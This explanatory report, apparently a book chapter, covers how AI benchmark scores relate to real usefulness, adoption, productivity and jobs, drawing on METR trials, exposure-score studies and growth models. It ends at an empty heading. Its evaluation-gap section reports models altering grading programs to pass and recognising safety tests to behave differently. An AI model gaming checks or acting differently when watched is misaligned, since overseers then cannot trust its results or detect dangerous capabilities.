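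Zhu's result is about how models rank, not whether any of them is good enough to employ. A model could come first on all twelve benchmarks and still produce work that no client would pay for. The leaderboard also reports GDPval as an Elo rating, which depends on comparisons between competitors, so a higher rating doesn't directly give the share of acceptable work.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a standard of that kind to six models, using tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in an article on how well Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra do real work. Those two models, which were among the six, have the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability. Epoch is one small research organisation, so its results may not hold across the economy, and a model that falls short of an employee's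 standard can still be a very useful assistant. But the test included the strongest public models of late 2026, so outdated technology can't explain the result.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to estimate the gap from figures OpenAI and Google published about their internal research. He calculated that, at 80% success, METR-type horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Part of the difference may come from his method, because he estimated the METR horizons from another index. The companies also chose which tasks to hand to AI and how to estimate their length.

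### Measuring help directly

Whether a model can pass a test or finish a job alone doesn't determine whether it saves or wastes people's time. Researchers therefore measure *uplift*, which is how much having AI improves people's performance.

In the best-known trial, which METR ran in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. The tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. OpenAI's o3, which came out during the trial, had a time horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, so a forecaster using that score might reasonably have expected the model to help.

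The programmers' familiarity with their projects may explain much of the mismatch. METR times people who are new to a task, somewhat like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who has maintained the same software for years may finish much faster and knows about unwritten requirements. AI therefore helps such a person less than the horizon suggests.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which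 probably made the problem worse.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to five hours each and doesn't speed up the others, so it saves 25 hours out of 100. If the programmer keeps the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

In the raw data, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker and colleagues think AI was probably helping more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but they call the data "only very weak evidence" of how much. Some programmers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their hours hard to record. People's reluctance to give up AI for $50 an hour shows that they value it, but the 2025 trial showed that users can misjudge how much time it saves.

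In November 2026 METR piloted a design that avoids this reluctance by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of their own time to make the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times, according to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026).

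The pilot is good evidence that a better model can be substantially more useful to the person working with it. It doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Its single task also had a clear numerical goal, and models do best on tasks of that kind. If METR repeated the pilot with several pairs of models and several kinds of task, forecasters could see how closely uplift tracks time horizon.

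People change what they do when they get AI, so even a perfect trial would not settle what "faster" means. A May 2026 analysis from METR separates uplift on old tasks, on new tasks and in value. For example, an analyst might write one 40-hour report a week without AI. With AI, the report takes 30 hours, an uplift of 1.3. An interactive chart that would take 40 hours by hand now takes four, an uplift of ten. The analyst switches to making ten charts a week, which clients together value at 1.5 times as much as the old report. All three figures are correct, but only the 1.5 describes the gain to the business. In a METR survey from the same month, 349 technical workers reported that the value of their work had increased by a median of between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains were so large.

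### The evaluation gap

The *evaluation gap* is the difference between how a model performs in tests and how useful or dangerous it is in the world. Tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's usefulness or danger.

Some scores are too high because the model found a shortcut. For example, it might alter the grading program instead of solving the problem. METR uses software to search for such cases and then has people review them, but any it misses count as successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now exploit loopholes more often and have become better at telling a test from real use. A model that recognises a safety test might behave differently during the test than in real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

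Contamination can also raise a score, because a model may have seen the answers or very similar problems during training. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the earlier set had very few tasks in some length ranges and that METR's sources publicly described the tasks' topics. Many of the tasks between two and four hours came from cybersecurity contests, so a developer could have lengthened its model's horizon by training it on such contests. The post did not show that any company had done this.

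Test tasks are also cleaner than real work, which has a similar effect. Real assignments often leave out important information, and part of the job is finding out what the client wants. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks. Their performance also dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of letting a program check it. Code can pass every automatic test and still be so badly organised that a colleague has to rewrite it.

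Other features of testing make models look less capable than they are. A model might do nearly all of a project correctly but be marked as failing because a login page blocked it or a tool crashed. In an office, someone would fix the login in a minute. Tests can also leave out software that makes a model more useful. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the improvement programmers noticed during 2025 came from tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which METR wasn't testing. METR's description of its methods now lists both among the tools it can choose from, so this criticism may be out of date.

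A different set of tasks can also reveal abilities that the main set misses. In April 2026, when METR's published horizons were still about half a day, it reported that on another benchmark, MirrorCode, AI agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks.

*Open-world evaluations* are meant to reduce errors in both directions. Researchers give a model a long, real task outside the laboratory and read through what it did. They can help it past an irrelevant obstacle and record that they did. They can also notice when it reached the goal by cheating. Because the task is real, it includes the unclear instructions and unexpected problems that benchmark designers usually remove.

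Each open-world evaluation takes so much effort that researchers can run only a few, and it is hard to repeat one under the same conditions. A success shows that something is possible but not how often it would happen. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is similar evidence. It showed that Claude could contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but it was one project, and Alpöge was there to guide it. Open-world evaluations are better than benchmarks for finding out whether a trend concerns anything people need, but worse for following the trend. Narayanan's co-author Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests but said that much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

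### What a score supports

A high test score is good evidence that a model can do clearly specified work whose results are easy to check. A large gap between two models' scores is also a reasonable guide to which will help people more. Scores are poor evidence of how many hours a model will save, as the 2025 trial showed.

For forecasts of timing, the rapid growth of time horizons makes some of the gaps less important than they look. If a use requires a horizon several times longer than a model has, the wait in months is

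3.6 × log₂(ratio).

Applied to the gaps above, this gives:

| Gap | Ratio | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 80% success, using GPT-5's curve | 5.5 | 9 months |
| From benchmark tasks to OpenAI's internal tasks, using Naam's estimate | 33 | 18 months |
| From 50% to 99% success, extrapolating GPT-5's curve | About 280 | 29 months |

On these assumptions, a 33-fold gap amounts to a delay of a year and a half and does not refute the benchmark. The delays would be longer if the doubling slowed or the gaps grew. Naam argues that the gaps are already growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

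The formula covers only work that resembles METR's automatically graded tasks. Forecasters would need several rounds of results like those of November 2026 to estimate how quickly AI is improving at judgement with slow feedback.

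## From useful work to adoption

A model may be capable of useful work long before many people use it for that. Economists often use *exposure scores* to try to forecast who will use AI. These scores estimate how much of an occupation or task AI could do or speed up. Raters assign them from job descriptions, without looking at whether anyone in those jobs uses AI. Researchers have since surveyed workers about their AI use, so we can check how well the scores predicted it.

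### How an exposure score works

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) set out the most widely used method in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, a US government database that describes what workers do. For each task, human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality. There were four possible labels:

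- E0: no.
- E1: yes, with the model alone.
- E2: only with extra software built on the model.
- E3: only if the model can also work with images.

An E1 task counts as 1, an E2 or E3 task as ½, and an E0 task as 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with more weight on the core ones.

O*NET lists 17 tasks for software developers. Here are three of them, with invented labels and equal weights:

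| Task | Label | No credit for extra software | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software to fix errors | E1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Develop or direct software testing | E2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Analyse users' needs to see if a design is feasible | E0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Exposure** | | **33%** | **50%** | **67%** |

Estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI depend heavily on how much weight they give to software that nobody has built yet. Using human ratings, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that only 3% of American workers had more than half of their tasks exposed to language models alone. Counting extra software and other kinds of generative AI raised the figure to as much as 49%. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, call this weight "a choice that no data can settle".

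The score also depends on how tasks are weighted. Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by the time workers spend on it. If the developer in the example spends 60% of the week analysing users' needs and 20% on each of the other tasks, the half-credit score falls from 50% to 30%.

Exposure estimates also depend on which AI model rates the tasks. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 when three leading models rated the same tasks. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (Yin, IZA World of Labor, 2026) reports that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. Labels can vary even with the same model: *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that changing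 only the randomness setting changed more than 20% of them. Giving the models news reports, research abstracts and workplace details reduced that figure to below 1.6%, which makes the labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

### How well the scores predict use

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 14,000 American workers in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026. Each respondent typed a job title and saw the ten tasks O*NET treats as most important for that occupation. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. If 100 respondents prepare research reports and 61 of them regularly use generative AI to do so, the adoption rate for that task is 61%.

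The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which might attract people who are comfortable with technology. However, the survey's estimates of ChatGPT use are close to those from another survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. The online survey probably misses some AI use that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions.

Bick and colleagues compared adoption with six exposure scores. Three were versions of the one by Eloundou and colleagues. The others were a 2021 score by Felten, Raj and Seamans, based on the abilities that each job requires, a 2020 score by Webb, based on patents, and a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock for suitability to machine learning. The table gives the share of the variation in adoption that each accounts for, which is the square of its correlation with adoption:

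| Exposure score | Across occupations | Across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 53% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, full credit for extra software | 50% | 44% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, half credit | 40% | 34% |
| Webb | 23% | – |
| Eloundou and colleagues, no credit | 5% | 7% |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 0.6% | – |

Bick and colleagues give the range across occupations as 5% to 53%, which leaves out the last row.

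The ratings of what a language model could do alone in 2023 barely predicted who would use AI two or three years later. The ratings that assumed a lot of extra software did much better. This may be because developers went on to build much of that software. It may also be because these ratings mostly separate desk jobs from manual ones, and people at desks use more AI. The success of the Felten score supports the second explanation, since the score came out before ChatGPT and can't have relied on knowledge of what it could do.

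Some occupations were far from the rate that their exposure would suggest. The expected rates below come from a line that Bick and colleagues fitted to the survey results, using the full-credit score:

| Occupation | Expected share using AI | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61% | 17% |
| Bank tellers | 52% | 18% |
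| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36% | 76% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The first four are clerical or customer-facing jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers often have to follow standard procedures and handle confidential records, and may have weaker technical skills or less incentive to experiment. They think the occupations with unexpectedly high use tend to offer more autonomy. A teacher can plan a lesson with AI without asking anyone, but a bank teller isn't free to paste a customer's account details into a chatbot.

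The clerical pattern is more convincing than the autonomy one. Several large clerical occupations use AI less than expected, whereas the jobs with unexpectedly high use also include laundry workers and shuttle drivers, who don't obviously have much autonomy. Bick and colleagues didn't measure autonomy, and they included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. With 20 respondents, an adoption rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so the largest gaps will tend to include flukes.

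### Why exposure fits countries better than workers

*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, calls exposure a "strong and robust predictor" of whether an individual uses AI. A strong average relationship can still leave most of the differences between individuals unexplained. In the American survey, the Felten score accounts for 53% of the variation across occupations but less than 9% between workers.

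Averaging produces most of this difference. Knowing a worker's exact occupation accounts for 17.6% of the variation in whether they use AI at work, and the Felten score accounts for 8.6%. The average for a whole occupation cancels out the differences between its workers, which leaves only the 17.6% to explain. The score's share of that is

8.6 / 17.6 ≈ 49%,

which is close to the 53% in the table. The score contains the same information in both cases, but an occupation's average is much easier to predict than one person's behaviour.

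The fit is better still for whole countries. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, calculated the exposure of 141 countries by averaging occupational scores, weighted by how many people work in each occupation. The results run from 0.14 in Burundi, where most people farm, to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has a very large financial sector. They compared these figures with three measures of AI use, and then tested whether exposure added anything to national income per person and the share of workers in white-collar jobs:

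| Measure of AI use | Exposure alone | Income alone | Income and white-collar share | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude use per person | 77% | 84% | 86% | 86% |
| Rank by ChatGPT use per person | 81% | 87% | 91% | 91% |
| Share of people using AI, from Microsoft | 61% | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Exposure adds at most 0.1 percentage points once the model includes the other two variables, because it is almost the same as the white-collar share, which alone accounts for 91% of the differences in exposure between countries. A forecaster could have predicted which countries would use the most AI about as well by ranking them by income, without measuring AI.

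The mix of jobs may still be one reason that richer countries use more AI, but it can't be the only one. The United States has an exposure of 0.323, compared with 0.217 for India. In the fitted relationship, a gap of 0.10 goes with a twelvefold difference in Claude use per person. Office and knowledge work accounts for 61% of jobs in the United States and 14% in India. Even if only these workers used Claude, and equally often in both countries, use per worker would be 4.4 times as high in the United States (61/14). Other causes would have to multiply that by nearly three to produce a twelvefold difference.

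Internet access could obviously explain some of the differences in AI use, but Murugan and colleagues didn't include it in their models, so we don't know how much it explains. Even if they had, its effect would be hard to separate from those of income and white-collar work, because internet access rises with both.

### What chat logs measure

AI companies have another way to find out what people use AI for. They take a sample of conversations and have software match each one to a task in O*NET. These records cover millions of real conversations, but they disagree about which tasks account for most of the use. Bick and colleagues compared the shares of 332 tasks in data from three companies and in their own survey. A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement:

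| | Survey | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | | |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.38 | |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

The task rankings are more similar across sources, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.69. Much of the disagreement comes from a few tasks with very large shares. For example, "Edit written materials or documents" accounts for 15.1% of use in OpenAI's data but 0.1% in the survey.

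People in many jobs edit documents, but O*NET lists editing as a separate task only for occupations that employ 2.4% of workers. For other workers who edit, it is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report. The software that classifies conversations usually has no information about the user's job. If an economics professor asks for help with some data, the matching O*NET task would be research in the professor's field, but the software may file the conversation under data analysis, a task that O*NET lists for other occupations.

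Even perfect classification wouldn't turn chat logs into adoption rates. The number of conversations about a task is

workers who do the task × share who use AI for it × conversations per user.

Suppose 1,000 people write newsletters, 20% of them use AI for it, and each user has five conversations a week about it. Another 50 people draft contracts, 80% of them use AI for it, and each user also has five conversations a week. A week's log will contain 1,000 conversations about newsletters and 200 about contracts, although adoption is four times as high for contracts.

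The users of any one product also differ from the workforce, and more data from the same users would not correct this. Computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations in the consumer version of Claude and 52% in the business version, but only 3.4% of American employment, according to *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026).

Some usage measures are also partly based on exposure ratings. Mouchel and colleagues point out that Anthropic's task-level measure records no use for any task that the original exposure ratings labelled E0 (no exposure), however many people use Claude for it. Comparing that measure with exposure scores is therefore partly circular.

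### Wide but shallow

The share of American workers who use AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis column *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which has the same title as the survey paper. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use it. Computer and information research scientists use it most, at 87%, and animal caretakers least, at 5%.

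Adoption is much lower for individual tasks. Only about 43% of tasks have an adoption rate above 20%, fewer than 3% have one above 50%, and none exceeds 70%. In the occupations that use AI most, nearly everyone uses it, but for different tasks. Among people who use AI at work, average weekly hours of use were roughly flat between late 2024 and May 2026. Existing users may still have been spending more hours with it, since new users who start with few hours could pull the average down.

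Chat logs also suggest that few occupations use AI for most of their tasks. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) found that only 0.4% of occupations used AI in at least three-quarters of their tasks, compared with 4% in an earlier analysis of Anthropic's data. The 0.4% figure comes from a smaller set of mostly older ChatGPT conversations, so it probably understates how extensively occupations use AI now.

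A large gap remains between what AI could do and what people use it for. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much time current models could save on every task in O*NET. Claude use was low for 79% of the tasks with substantial predicted savings. The real gap could be smaller, because people may do some of these tasks with other companies' products and the estimates come from simulated workers.

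### What holds back deeper use

Bick and colleagues describe the choice to use AI with a simple condition. A worker uses it for a task when

gain from AI > barriers of the task + barriers of the worker.

Suppose AI could save a medical secretary 60 minutes a week on letters. If removing patients' details first takes 40 minutes, and learning to use the tool and checking its work takes another 30, the tool isn't worth using. With practice, the 30 minutes might fall to 10, which would make it worthwhile. A better model would also help by saving more time. But capability tests mainly help estimate the time saved, so they can't show how close a worker is to adopting the tool.

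Privacy and liability plausibly limit AI use in many of the tasks where it is unexpectedly low. Only 5% of the people who prescribe treatments use AI for it, compared with the 25% that exposure would suggest, and only 8% of those who check documents for accuracy or compliance do, compared with 28%. Privacy rules and proprietary systems were also the most common obstacles for Wan and colleagues' simulated workers, apart from the basic limits of a chatbot, such as being unable to do physical work. Neither study asked real workers what stopped them. Legal research is a counterexample. Mistakes there are serious too, yet 50% of the people who do it use AI, compared with an expected 28%. Perhaps lawyers are more willing because they can look up a citation before relying on it.

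The evidence for skill is better. Among workers who use AI for at least one task, those who were already using it six months earlier use it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users in similar jobs. Keen people may simply have started earlier, so Bick and colleagues also checked whether workers are more likely to use AI for a given task when their other tasks are ones for which AI is popular nationally. They were, and a 10-point rise in use on a person's other tasks went with a rise of 5 to 7 points on the given task. This suggests that people who learn to use AI for one task carry the skill over to others, provided that keen users don't choose jobs with more tasks suited to AI.

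Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The task accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding the worker's identity raises this to 44%, while age, sex, race and education add less than two percentage points. But differences between workers include differences between their employers, who may pay for a good AI tool or ban all of them, and we can't separate the effects of worker and employer using this survey.

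Cost and trust are harder to assess. A chatbot subscription is cheap compared with a salary, but Bick and colleagues suggest that some tasks also need new equipment, access to company data or an expensive reorganisation. They also list workers' beliefs about AI as a possible influence on adoption, but could not test this directly.

Sometimes the barrier is legal, and no time savings can overcome it. Suppose a state lets an AI system issue new prescriptions, but only in stages. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review each one after it is issued up to the 500th patient, and then check a weekly sample.

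The length of each stage depends on the number of new patients, so a better model would not shorten the stages unless it attracted more people. At 10 new patients a week, the first stage would last 10 weeks and the second another 40. At 100 a week, the two together would take five weeks. The rules and the number of patients would therefore be more useful for forecasting the spread of such a system than its score on a medical exam.

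Rules can also speed up adoption, because an AI system can't prescribe without a state's permission. Utah already lets an AI system renew prescriptions for common medicines. In the hypothetical scheme, the physicians' reviews would show how often they disagreed with the system on real patients, which could help the state decide whether to let AI prescribe for more serious conditions.

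## From adoption to output, wages and jobs

To turn adoption into a growth forecast, an economist needs to know how much of the economy the affected tasks make up and how much AI saves on them. The usual way to combine these numbers is *Hulten's theorem*, which the American economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978:

gain in total factor productivity = tasks' share of GDP × average cost saving on those tasks

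Hulten's theorem implies that if bookkeeping makes up 1% of GDP and AI makes it 30% cheaper, economy-wide productivity rises by about 0.3%. The theorem is exact only for very small changes but is a reasonable approximation for modest ones.

### Acemoglu's forecast

In 2024 the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to forecast how much AI would raise American productivity over ten years. He published the final version as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). His inputs were:

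- Tasks that AI could do or speed up make up 19.9% of the economy.
- Firms will find AI worth using for 23% of those tasks within ten years.
- AI cuts the labour cost of a task by 27%.
- Labour is 53.5% of the total cost of a task.

Multiplying them gives

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066,

or 0.66% over the decade, which is less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because researchers had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn, and he lowered the estimate to about 0.53%.

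The 27% is the average of two early experiments. In one, 453 professionals did writing tasks, and access to ChatGPT cut their time by about 40%, according to the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026). The adoption figure is shakier because Acemoglu had no equivalent estimate for language models. It comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated how much of the visual work that AI could do would be worth automating at the prices of the time.

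We can change the inputs one at a time to see which matters most. The alternatives below are invented, but none is far-fetched for the 2030s:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Saving on labour rises from 27% to 50% | 1.2% |
| Exposed share rises from 19.9% to 40% | 1.3% |
| Adoption rises from 23% to 80% | 2.3% |
| Both improvements in capability, same adoption | 2.5% |
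| All three | 8.6% |

Adoption changes the estimated gain more than either improvement in capability does, and nearly as much as the two together. This ranking depends on the range assumed for each input, since doubling any input doubles the result. If every firm used AI wherever it could help, but models never improved, the gain would be 2.9%. If AI could do every task in the economy without any labour, but adoption stayed at 23%, the gain would be 12%. Adoption therefore matters more over a few years, and capability could matter more in the long run. The two are hard to separate because a better model gives firms more reason to adopt it.

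The larger results in this exercise are only illustrative, because Hulten's theorem becomes unreliable when costs change a lot. The theorem also counts only savings on tasks that people already do, so it misses the value of, say, a new service that a small firm could not have offered without AI. This may be a serious omission. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 corporate executives. In a later column, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026), they report that the gains from AI seem to come mainly from innovation and new demand, and less from cutting costs. They also found that executives perceive larger gains than their firms' figures show, so the total gain may be smaller than the survey suggests.

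*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismissed AI's effect on scientific research in a single sentence. Making a task cheaper raises output once, but faster research could raise the growth rate year after year. The post argues that productivity growth could double just because more fields start to use computing-intensive methods. This is speculative, but a forecast that leaves out research can't be an upper limit on AI's effects.

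### Weak links

When changes are large, the result depends on how easily people can replace expensive tasks with cheap ones. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution* (σ). If σ is zero, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, so more of one task is worthless without more of the others. The higher σ is, the more people can use tasks that have become cheap in place of others.

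Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti worked out what would happen if AI made one input infinitely productive while the others stayed the same. For σ below 1, Autor gives their result as

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where s is the input's share of total costs. Software is about 2% of American GDP. If σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive software raises GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. The tasks that AI hasn't improved hold everything else back, which is why economists call them *weak links*.

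The gain rises very steeply as AI takes over more of the economy:

| Share of costs that AI makes free (σ = ½) | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Extrapolating from the first 20% would therefore badly underestimate the effect of the last 20%. The result is also sensitive to σ. For software's 2% share, the gain is 0.7% if σ is 0.25 and 20% if σ is 0.9. Capability tests can help estimate s but not σ, which depends on what customers want and how firms produce it.

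Weak links also determine wages. As long as output depends on some tasks that only people can do, the value of an extra hour of human work rises along with output. If machines can do everything, an hour of human work is worth only the computing it saves. Autor asks whether anyone would miss us if we didn't turn up for work. If machines could do everything, there would still be plenty of work, but it wouldn't matter whether people did it.

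Jones and Tonetti's growth scenarios differ just as sharply. Growth explodes if AI eventually automates every task, but if some tasks always need people, it ends up at about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. In their baseline, the automated share of tasks keeps rising and growth explodes, but slowly.

Economists who expect an early growth explosion usually put more weight on research. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model an economy in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In their model, the share of work that AI has automated in each of several sectors is multiplied by a factor, which is larger where returns to research diminish more slowly. Growth accelerates without limit if the results add up to more than 1. For research on computer hardware the factor is 1/0.2, or 5, so automating slightly more than a fifth of that research would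 be enough even if AI automated nothing else.

A fifth seems small compared with the table above, where making 20% of costs free raises output by only a quarter. Much of the difference comes from σ, which Davidson and colleagues set to 1 within each sector. As Autor points out, this rules out bottlenecks by assumption. Automating the paperwork around an experiment won't set off an explosion if the experiment still has to wait for a chip factory.

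Estimates for particular sciences suggest that such waiting matters a good deal. Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that computer science and statistics could produce up to 15 times as much research if AI did all the non-physical work, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). Chemistry and biology could produce only three or four times as much, because people would still have to run the laboratories.

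Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, adds investment to the same loop. Companies buy computing power, which lets AI automate a larger share of tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. The model's user has to specify how much computing power it takes to automate a given share of tasks. A forecast from capabilities depends most on this relationship, which benchmark scores don't provide.

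### Chains of tasks

The models discussed so far treat each task separately. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that the order of tasks matters. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. She could ask AI to help with each of the three middle steps and check its work every time, or she could ask for the report, let AI find and analyse the data, and check only the end result. Demirer and colleagues call steps combined in this second way a *chain*.

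Chains save checking, but they fail more often, because every step has to go right. Suppose each of the three steps takes an hour by hand. Writing a request and checking the result takes 30 minutes, however many steps it covers, and if the result is wrong she has to try again. If AI gets each step right with probability p, one step takes her 30/p minutes on average and a chain of three takes 30/p³:

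| AI's success rate per step | By hand | AI, checking every step | AI, one chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 minutes | 225 minutes | 469 minutes |
| 70% | 180 minutes | 129 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 90% | 180 minutes | 100 minutes | 41 minutes |

These invented numbers illustrate why AI can improve for a long time without apparent effect. When the model's score doubles from 20% to 40%, the data scientist still does everything by hand. She starts to use it somewhat above 50%, and by 70% the chain is clearly best. Peyman Shahidi, a co-author of the paper, told MIT Sloan that until firms reach such a threshold, "the costs of adopting AI dominate the gains". Demirer and colleagues see this as one explanation for the productivity J-curve.

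Chains can also lead firms to automate tasks that people do better. Suppose the data scientist can find the data in 20 minutes, while using AI with a 90% success rate would take 33 minutes of her time. Judged alone, that step should stay with her. But if she does it herself and chains the other two steps, the total is 20 + 37 = 57 minutes, compared with 41 for the full chain. A forecaster who assessed her job task by task would wrongly predict that she would still find the data herself.

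AI should therefore help more when the tasks it can do directly follow one another. A lecturer can hand over background reading, slides and examples together when preparing a class. A tutor does the same activities between a student's questions, so there are few consecutive tasks to hand over. Two jobs with equal exposure scores could therefore use AI very differently.

Demirer and colleagues tested this with exposure ratings and records of how people use Claude. They found that the tasks people give to AI tend to be next to each other in an occupation's sequence of tasks. Among occupations with the same exposure, those whose exposed tasks are scattered use AI for fewer of those tasks. When similar tasks occur in two occupations, AI is more likely to do the task in the occupation where it also does the neighbouring ones. The evidence is weaker because GPT, not workers, supplied the order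 of tasks in each occupation. If GPT tended to put similar tasks side by side, some of the clustering would appear even without chains.

### Two thresholds

A firm's output depends on how well its workers work together as well as on how good each one is. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, separates *competence*, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from *coordination*, which is how well workers build on each other's efforts. Imas, Koh and Legg stress that their model produces scenarios, not forecasts.

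In one example economy, six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. Each firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which gives more weight to the lower score. A coder alone has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 3 on both skills has a competence of 3, so it would beat every person in a test but be less competent than the team. Nearly all AI benchmarks test a single model against a single person, so they would not show the team's advantage.

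Output per worker in a firm of m workers with average coordination c is

competence × e^(1.75m / (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1).

The exponential stands for the benefits of dividing up the work, which level off as the firm grows. The last factor represents time lost in meetings and misunderstandings, and it shrinks as m rises if c is below 1. Together they give a best size of

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

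Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every worker becomes twice as good at coding and writing, the firm produces twice as much but has no reason to grow. Better coordination has a very different effect:

| Average coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (coders and writers) | 6 |
| 0.90 | 16 or 17 |
| 0.97 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or above | No limit |

When the value for AI agents exceeds 1, the largest firm is always the most productive, and in a big enough market a single AI firm takes over the market. Small markets can still support human firms.

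In this model, employment can fall gradually or all at once, depending on which of AI's abilities improves. When AI's task skills rise from 3 to 3.4 and its coordination stays at 0.96, a mixed firm gradually replaces its specialists and has none left by the time task skills reach about 3.3. When task skills stay at 4 and coordination rises from 0.80, all twelve specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85. At that point AI-only firms become cheaper, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. This happens well below the coordination threshold of 1, so a forecaster waiting for that threshold would miss the job losses until after they had happened.

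Wages can fall without anyone losing a job. In the example, if AI only matches the average person working alone, all twelve specialists and both coordinators stay employed, but the specialists' pay drops from 4.15 to 2.90 because AI firms push down the price of what the specialists make.

Imas and colleagues think that poor coordination helps explain why such capable models have changed the economy so little. They cite 2025 experiments in which teams of AI agents failed on 41 to 87% of tasks, partly because they lost information when handing work to one another. Models have improved a lot since then, so those rates are probably out of date. The researchers also call the formula somewhat ad hoc, and a single number may not capture real coordination. But their general point is plausible, and the best-known capability tests don't measure coordination.

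### Output so far

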